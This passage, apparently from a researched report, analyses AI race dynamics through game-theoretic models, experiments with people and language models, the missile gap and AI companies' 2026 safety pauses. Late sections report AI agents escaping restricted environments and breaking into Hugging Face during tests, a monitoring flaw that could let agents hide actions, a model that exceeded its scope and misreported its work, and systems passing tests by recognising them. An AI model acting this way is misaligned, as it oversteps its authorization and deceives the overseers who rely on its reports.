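In both examples so far, everyone already understands how bad a disaster would be. Models of AI development give conflicting answers about whether developers would stop racing if they believed the danger was greater, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what happens when a developer waits.

Work on voluntary ethical guidelines offers the hopeful answer. By 2019 a survey had found at least 84 documents with principles for AI research, and hardly any had a means of enforcement. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) ask when researchers would follow such principles anyway. They model 100 researchers in groups of up to 20. A researcher who follows the principles gives up part of her resources. If too few people in her group follow them, everyone in the group may lose some or all of what they have.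 Researchers tend to copy colleagues who are doing better, and occasionally they change their behaviour at random.

Cooperation works best in the simulations when groups are small, the sacrifice is small and people believe that failure would be risky. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each researcher loses 0.1 by following the guideline and 0.5 on average if the group fails, and that half the group must comply to prevent failure. If each of the others has a 50% chance of complying, a researcher's own choice decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four, but only 18% of the time in a group of 20. Complying therefore saves her 0.19 on average in the small group, which is more than the 0.1 she gives up, but only 0.09 in the large one. If she believed that she would lose 0.8 from failure, complying would be worthwhile in the large group too.

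The simulations contain no prize for finishing first, and their results depend largely on the threshold. Once enough people comply, the group is safe, so one person's restraint can prevent the whole loss. A company that stops racing while four rivals continue cannot count on preventing it. The model fits a professional norm, such as reviewing experiments before publication, better than a contest between large companies.

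Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic about the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. He argues that when two developers share the harm from any disaster, the size of that harm has no effect on whether they race.

Suppose the AI costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of working. If it works, the developer who deploys it first gains 40 and the rival gets nothing. If it fails, it causes a disaster in which each developer loses 200. The developer who deploys expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18, and the rival expects −0.2 × 200 = −40. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the AI, but being first is better than being second by 22. If each developer lost 1,000 in a disaster, the figures would be −178 and −200, and the difference would still be 22, because both developers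 face the same expected loss from a disaster.

With these numbers, a developer would rather be first than second whenever the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is profitable for the developer itself only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A greater danger widens this region without making either developer wait longer. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, for example, the upper limit rises to 262.5. A planner who counted both developers' losses would require a value of at least 112.5 in the original case. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends this kind of race to any number of developers.

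The cancellation is correct, but it depends on comparing first place with second place. A developer who waits may find that the rival waits too. The table shows this case with the original numbers. If both deploy, we assume a coin toss decides who is first, so each expects the average of −18 and −40.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −40, −18 |
| **A deploys** | −18, −40 | −29, −29 |

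This is another assurance game. A does better by waiting if it thinks B is less than about 62% likely to deploy. If a disaster caused a loss of 1,000, this threshold would rise to about 94%. A greater danger does deter the developers here, because waiting gives them some chance of avoiding it altogether.

Tan deliberately excludes this possibility. He describes a race that has already begun, in which each side assumes that the other will continue, so a developer who waits can expect only a rival's victory or a rival's disaster. That may accurately describe what some developers believe, but it assumes that no one can still stop, and whether anyone can is the most important question. His result explains why fear alone may not end a race between developers who have given up on restraint, but it does not show that fear is useless to developers who could verify that their rivals had stopped.

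*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing, and finds that a joint pause can be stable if the danger is great enough. It assumes that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning safely has a value of 1, but the harm from losing control of AI may be far greater than 1. As this harm increases, the game can change from one in which both states race to one in which they may both race or both pause, depending on trust. If the harm is great enough, each state prefers to pause.

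The states in this model are most inclined to race when their capabilities are nearly equal, much like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and statements by researchers as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. But the outcome in the model depends on how governments weigh that danger against losing to a rival, and public worry may have little effect on their judgment.

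Fear can also speed up a race if each developer sincerely believes that it is the safest, though at most one can be right. Suppose in Tan's example that each developer gives its own AI an 80% chance of working but its rival's only 70%. It now expects to lose 60 by coming second, so being first is better by 42 instead of 22. If a disaster cost 1,000, being first would be better by 122. A developer that fears a catastrophe more therefore has a stronger motive to stop its rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium".

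### How much of the danger comes from rivalry?

Real developers may ignore most of the harm they cause, like the five firms, and also want to win, like Armstrong and colleagues' teams. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two motives and estimate their size.

His model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their systems more capable. Safety research continues in the meantime, so a slower company reaches each stage with better knowledge of how to avoid a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If they survive, they divide the industry's value, half of which is a prize more likely to go to a company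 that arrives early.

Each company must decide whether another month of delay is worthwhile. If the three acted together, they would accept the delay as long as it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25%, which is what they lose by receiving their profits a month later. (The hazard is a sum of monthly risks, so it is not quite a probability.) A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it demands three times as large a reduction, or 0.75%. Delay would also reduce its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5% to the reduction it demands. It therefore refuses any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3%.

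In the main scenario, the companies spend half of their computing power on capabilities. They finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%. This rule ignores the interests of customers and everyone else, so the race leaves the companies themselves worse off as well as endangering outsiders.

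To find out how much the contest contributes, Gan awards the prize at random, regardless of which company finishes first. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. If he instead keeps the contest but makes each company count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%. The two reductions add up to 105 percentage points, but making both changes removes only 69, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also more willing to take risks for the prize. The contest's share of the problem therefore depends on which motive Gan removes first, and he also reports the average of the two orders. The table includes a second version of the scenario, in which a full-speed race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe.

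| | Main scenario | Less dangerous scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in a race | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the difference, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Rivalry is thus the larger cause on average when the technology is very dangerous, while neglect of shared harm is slightly larger in the milder scenario. These figures illustrate how the motives interact, but they are poor estimates of either one. Gan assumed that companies would spend half of their computing power on capabilities and then chose a contest strong enough to produce that result, so the strength of the contest is partly an assumption, not a measurement of how companies respond to the prize. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whereas Gan also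 cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates for similar dangers are 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk were below about 12%, no contest in his model could explain the assumed speed.

The model suggests that restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. If one company slowed to the pace that would be best for all three together, its two rivals would reduce the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall only to 57%. More competitors also increase the danger, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four.

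Safety work can be partly self-defeating in such a race, because companies that feel safer put more of their remaining computing power into capabilities. In the model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model it can reduce the danger somewhat but does not end the race.

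The race would end if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. None could get ahead, because each company's research would move the whole industry forward. The companies would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This does not contradict the warning about public information in *Racing to the Precipice*, because knowing that a rival is ahead is different from having what the rival has. Gan's version leaves out foreign competitors and people who might misuse the published findings. Real companies would also be tempted to keep their best results to themselves for a few months.

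### A similar danger without rivalry

Several developers can produce a risk that none of them wants, even if they have identical goals and no interest in winning. Suppose five laboratories have each discovered how to make a dangerous virus, and each must decide whether to publish the method. They all want what is best for the world, and the right decision is to keep the method secret. Each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and one publication is enough to reveal the method. The chance that all five keep it secret is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one publishes.

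This is the unilateralist's curse, a term Tan credits to 2016 work by Bostrom and colleagues. It arises because the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. With 20 laboratories, the chance of a wrong publication would be 88%, even though each laboratory would be just as careful as before. If the laboratories shared misleading evidence, their mistakes would tend to coincide, and the chance would be closer to 10%.

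Here the laboratories can solve the problem by deciding together. If publication required the agreement of at least three of the five, the chance of a wrong publication would be less than 1%. Requiring all five to agree would make it almost impossible, but a method that the world needed would then have a 41% chance of being suppressed, because any one laboratory could block it by mistake. A majority vote is therefore better if the two mistakes are equally bad, but a veto is better if publication could cause a catastrophe and delay would do little harm.

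In the five-firm example, a vote to keep the safeguard would not be enough to make the firms keep it. Every firm could understand the danger and vote in favor, yet still gain 5 by breaking the agreement. Convincing a laboratory of the danger would stop it from publishing by mistake, but a firm that skips the safeguard already knows about the danger, so it needs a different incentive.

Tan applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to developers who race because each considers itself the safest. They resemble the laboratories in that the developer most optimistic about its own precautions is likely to move first, but they also expect a rival to act if they wait. An independent comparison of their safety measures might convince one of them that it had been overconfident, but to stop racing, it would also have to believe that the other would not use the delay to win.

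## Do companies, states and people race as the models predict?

In the models, developers take risks because a rival might get ahead. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, although the stakes are small. Arms races and the recent conduct of AI companies involve much larger stakes, but it is harder to tell why somebody took a risk or held back.

### An AI race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, put them into pairs and asked each person to play a company in a technological race. In every round, the two players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won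 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

In each round, the players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. At the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race. The more often she had chosen Unsafe, the more likely this was. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on her group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a loser faced none.

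The table shows what each player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Points if both always choose Safe | Points if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
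| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In the 90% group, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always chose Safe would have earned more than eight times as much as two who never chose it.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general willingness to gamble would influence their choices. Neither prediction held. Members of the 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the others, a barely statistically significant difference.

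The rules may explain why a higher maximum risk had so little effect. If one player chooses Safe in all nine rounds, the other can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once. Even in the 90% group, this gives her only a 10% chance of a setback, and she can expect about 99 points instead of the 59 from a tie. But her rival sees the move and can respond in the next round.

Players did seem to respond to their rivals' choices. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. This is the experiment's best evidence that risk-taking spreads between competitors. However, the link is about half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others.

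The claim in the paper's title has weaker support. Each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. This effect is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

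Their own theory, an evolutionary model in which players imitate strategies that earn more, fits the results only loosely. At its main setting, the model predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time in the 10% group, 98% in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group. People's behaviour differed far less between the groups. The model fits better if success has little influence on whom players imitate and they often try strategies at random.

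The game also leaves out the shared disaster, because a setback harms only the player who took the risk. It therefore tests how people respond to pressure from a rival, but not how they treat a danger to everyone. A shared danger could make them take more risks or fewer. A careful player who loses this race keeps her points, but a careful developer would also suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so she would have less reason to accept second place. On the other hand, somebody who will risk £2 of her own may be unwilling to risk other people's lives.

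### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time.

These averages don't show how differently the models and people played. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so at these two levels it was closer to the evolutionary theory than people were. The rival's last choice best predicted what people did, and among the seven models this was clearly true only of Claude Sonnet 5. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people's games included all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games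 fell into three.

Many theoretical models predict that more competitors mean more danger. University of Chicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one of them. The language models did not choose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

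Two findings count against treating the programs as substitutes for human developers. A sentence describing the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also found that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results would matter more if companies let such systems make real competitive decisions, because a small change in the instructions could then greatly change how much risk a company took.

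### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

States have raced for much higher stakes, and in one case the United States tried to close a Soviet lead that did not exist. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to America in about half an hour. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither committee, a group of experts, warned President Eisenhower that American bombers could soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack.

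In August 1958 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. These figures were based on what Soviet industry could build, not on what Soviet leaders had decided to build, a distinction that was easily lost in public debate.

Several people had reasons to encourage the fear. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate the new land-based missiles, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment. But the flights had covered only part of the Soviet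 Union, and he did not want to reveal them.

In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful of operational missiles of this kind; historians often put the number at four. The first model was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders waited for a better one. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States already had.

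The American build-up continued anyway. Kennedy had accelerated the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes soon after he took office. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 54 larger Titan II missiles on land, and 656 missiles on 41 submarines. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its forces during the 1960s and overtook the United States in land-based missiles around the end of the decade.

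The models fit the early years quite well, since American leaders responded to what they thought a rival was doing, but they fit the later years less well. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only cause, the new estimates should have slowed the programme. Models that treat each state as a single player leave out the politicians, generals and manufacturers who may want to continue the programme after the original reason has gone.

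Some of the build-up gave the Soviet Union less reason to strike first, because missiles in submarines and underground silos are harder to destroy than bombers at an airfield. The missile gap is strong evidence that states can race because of false information, but weaker evidence that racing always makes both sides less safe.

### What companies have promised

AI companies also have to guess what their rivals are doing, and two of them have written rules that take rivals into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready, regardless of what others did. Under Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. It argues that if careful developers stopped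 alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, and then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a similar system is available without them.

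This reasoning works much better for misuse than for accidents. If a terrorist can get the same help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal to help may achieve little. But if OpenAI's own model might escape its control, a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's precautions any less useful, because without them there would be two dangerous systems instead of one.

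Anthropic's argument depends on how much developers differ. Gan's model assumes three equally careful companies, and if one slows down alone, a catastrophe still becomes noticeably less likely. A pause by a much more careful company could do less good, or even some harm, because its less careful rivals might gain customers and influence. But every company has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one, and outsiders can't easily check.

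Both rules resemble the behaviour of players who choose Safe until a rival chooses Unsafe. Such a policy can encourage restraint if rivals value it, but it can also spread risk-taking, especially if a company misjudges what its rivals are doing. The rules show that both companies want to be free to respond to competition, but not that either has lowered a safeguard because of it.

In place of its old commitment, Anthropic puts more weight on published goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists goals the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". It records that, almost three months before the target date, Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. A missed public goal can embarrass a company, but Anthropic chooses the goals and can change them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development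 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish policy proposals on the speed of AI research.

OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company's new monitoring required about 20% more computing power. That is a disadvantage in a race, because OpenAI could have used the same computers to train models or serve customers.

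### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI found security risks in Astra, its next model, and stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks, as Miranda (2026) reports in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

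OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

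In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. OpenAI advertised that the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

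Less than two weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* describes a six-week delay lasting until January, when Anthropic will decide whether to extend it. The company had moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others.

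A company that delays releasing a model, rather than training it, protects the public from that model but can still use the time to develop the next one. Rivals who know this have little reason to slow their own research.

### Why did they hold back?

These pauses are evidence against the simplest picture of a race, in which nobody ever stops. They are weaker evidence against the models, most of which allow a company to take precautions when it loses little by waiting or when waiting protects it from a large loss. In Gan's model, even a company acting alone accepts a delay that reduces the hazard enough, and two weeks spent repairing a known security hole could easily do that. The pace that would be best for all the companies together is much slower than the one a company would choose alone.

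OpenAI's own security failures best explain its training pauses. The pauses followed specific problems, and the company ended the second on 1 October, after fixing the flaws it had found. OpenAI had much to lose if its agents escaped again, so even a company with no competitors and no concern for the public could have made the same decision.

Holding back GPT-6.1 was also partly ordinary quality control, because customers don't want a program that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A model that customers loved but that endangered mainly other people would be a more revealing test of whether companies race.

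Fear of liability probably contributed, although the evidence is circumstantial, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that legal advice led to a pause. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. Investors could also care about that risk, as OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was about to list its shares. But investors also want growth, so they can push against a pause too.

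Expected regulation gives companies a different reason to adopt safety rules early. A developer that thinks a law is coming loses less by adopting its requirements in advance, and may gain some influence over what the law says. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards those proposals. He argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. This fits both a company that hopes its rivals will soon have to follow the same rules and one that sincerely wants those rules.

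Conviction most plausibly explains at least part of Anthropic's November decision. Amodei said that the delay was not connected to any known or suspected incident. The decision came just after a rival had released a stronger product, when the experiment with paired players suggests that a company would take more risks. It also seems to go beyond what Anthropic's written policy required. Yet a six-week delay is a modest sacrifice, and the company had already completed its stock market listing.

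Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not. He adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

Competition can sometimes encourage safety. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Zvi finds the effect useful but suspects that some recruits mention safety to fit in. His larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the frontier to set an example, which also encourages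 its rivals to go faster.

Anthropic's review in January could help separate these explanations. If Anthropic extends the delay while rivals release better models, and no new incident or law forces it to, conviction will look like a more likely explanation. If it resumes on schedule, the result will be ambiguous, because it may really have finished the safety work.

### The case against a general race to the bottom

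In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that races are an old problem with familiar solutions. American garment factories neglected fire safety, and steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies also competed at the expense of safety, because workers and customers bore much of the cost and could not easily judge the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say these races ended once regulation made the companies bear the costs. They therefore expect races in particular industries, which those industries' regulators can deal with, rather than a general race to the bottom.

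Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI concerns four self-driving car companies. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and, when they wrote in 2025, was about to shut down. Uber, whose crash in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though they thought it too early to say how much its attitude to safety would harm it. Later events have supported their view of Waymo, which *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) describes as the US market leader.

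Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause success in these cases. That is convincing for Cruise, because a company without a licence cannot carry passengers. It is less clear for Waymo, because Alphabet, which owns both Waymo and Google, can afford careful testing and years of losses. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of caution from the effect of money. Still, the comparison shows that the least careful competitor does not always win.

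Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a case that went the other way, in which TikTok pressured other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond. They think the cases differ because people can usually trace a car crash to a manufacturer, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes. Companies therefore benefit from safety when customers and regulators can see who caused the damage.

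They expect even less of a race between countries, since the accidents caused by lax rules mostly happen at home. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off a race like the nuclear arms race and provoked a public backlash in many countries. But they exclude military AI, where the missile gap is the more relevant precedent. The argument also assumes that the damage stays local. A government that took a small risk of a worldwide catastrophe would impose most of the expected harm on people in other countries.

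Catastrophic risks weaken the argument about companies too, because customers may get no warning. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful one has a 0.01% chance. After ten years, the careless developer still has a 90% chance of a clean record. Customers would then have no reason to prefer the careful one, which has probably been slower or more expensive. By contrast, a robotaxi company that causes a serious crash every month reveals its carelessness within a year.

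Punishment afterwards does not solve this problem, since a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very large company with a poor attitude to accidents "might take down civilization with it" before the market puts it out of business. They regard such a concentration of power as the bigger problem and want policies that spread power more widely and make society more resilient. Those policies could help if the danger comes from one dominant company, but they would not remove the incentives of several companies that could each cause the same catastrophe.

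Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears about uncontrollable AI by arguing that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. A system that interpreted its orders too literally would fail these early trials. This is a reasonable expectation for many ordinary defects, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well in tests because it recognises them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can learn to detect such deception and that AI will help them do it.

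The Hugging Face intrusion shows a gap in this reply. Narayanan and Kapoor worry much more about competition to deploy AI than to develop it, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. If a system is capable enough, the tests meant to show whether it is safe can themselves be dangerous.

The same incident also counts against the most pessimistic view, because it was a warning and OpenAI responded to it. Some routes to catastrophe probably produce smaller failures first, but others may not, such as an engineered virus that nobody notices until it has spread. Derek Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor, writes that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. People could survive that period with steamboats and factories because each disaster was limited. If a technology could cause a global catastrophe, inspections and standards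 would have to come before the first disaster, so legislators would need to act on near misses and test results.

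## What lets competitors hold back?

Rivals sometimes have reasons to slow down even when no law forces them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, works out when two companies that care only about profit would develop AI at a safe pace. This depends mostly on how much the companies themselves would lose in a disaster and how soon each can see what the other is doing.

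### Keeping pace with safety

In this model, each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum called racing. Safety research raises the highest safe level of capability at a steady rate, but more slowly than a racing company advances. If the more advanced company goes above that level, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the danger grows the further it goes. A company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

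The companies can restrain each other by following what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy:

- If both are below the threshold, they race, because racing is still safe.
- When they are level and on the threshold, both advance exactly as fast as safety research does.
- If they are level but a little above it, both pause until safety research catches up.
- If one company is behind, it races. The leader goes on to a distance above the threshold that suits it, which may be where it already is, and then waits for its rival or for safety research.

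The leader gives up its lead, even if it cares only about profit, because a rival that has caught up will slow down too. Restraint is easier to begin early, because once the companies are far above the threshold, a pause would have to be long and the dangerous systems they already have would remain a danger throughout it. Under this strategy, both companies would then keep racing.

An example shows when the strategy is an equilibrium. Suppose that racing raises a company's own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, so profits grow by 10% a year if both race. Safety research advances at half the racing speed, so profits grow by 5% a year if both keep to the threshold. If the companies discount future profits by 15% a year, keeping to the threshold for ever is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 years of current profits to each. If both race for ever, each gets 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *d*), where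 *d* is the yearly danger above the threshold. For simplicity, *d* here does not depend on the distance.

| Yearly danger | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.0 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 7% | 10.0 | 8.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10.0 | 5.9 | Pacing |

When the danger from racing is 3%, both companies prefer to race. Each can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace would last. At 7%, both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. At 12%, a company that is ahead gains by slowing down, even if its rival never does. It gives up ten percentage points of profit growth but avoids the 12% danger until its rival catches up, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. The boundaries between these cases are at 5% and 10%.

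In the top row, a danger of 3% a year adds up to a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. The public would hardly accept that risk, but the companies do because they count only their own lost profits, like the firms that came out ahead even when all of them skipped a safeguard. Self-interest alone restrains companies only when the danger is very large. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about some of the losses to society.

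Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. In Gan's model, extra safety work led companies to speed up. These results are compatible because companies that keep pace with faster safety research also speed up, but they stay in the safe zone.

### Why hidden progress hurts

So far, each company could see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time. A company that breaks the agreement can race during this time before its rival finds out. If the delay is one year and a company developing safely advances half as fast as one that races, the company that cheats gains a lead equal to half a year of racing. Its rival can then race too, but the lead is permanent because both companies are now moving at the same speed.

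With the numbers above, pacing can survive a delay of up to 4.7 years if the danger is 7%, but only 2.1 years if it is 6%. Above the 10% boundary, it can survive any delay. The 4.7-year and 2.1-year limits are long because everything in the example happens slowly. If profits, safety research, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, the limits would fall to between two and six months.

This result counts against one popular idea of slowing down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from some dangerous products, but it would also lengthen the time in which rivals cannot see each other's progress. The model probably understates the problem, because in it, a system is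 dangerous only after release, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

### Dilemma or assurance game?

By July 2026, many people in the industry thought that a slowdown might become necessary but that no company could risk stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has long objected to that kind of description. She argues that winning is not worth much in a race that may end in disaster for everybody, and that a developer may do best to hold back if the others do. She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprinting could drown everyone.

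The race is then an assurance game, as in the case above with a 7% yearly danger, and the developers need good evidence about each other more than penalties for cheating.

Grace's argument works only for developers who believe in the danger. Suppose one company puts the yearly risk at 7% and its rival puts it at 3%. The first company would hold back if its rival did, but the rival would race even if it were certain the first would hold back. The two would have to agree on how dangerous their systems are before inspecting each other's laboratories could help, so shared testing is as important as trust.

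### Ostrom's principles applied to AI developers

In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom listed eight features that long-lived commons tend to have, which she called design principles. She did not claim that they guarantee success. She derived them from pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, and some apply better than others to a handful of AI companies.

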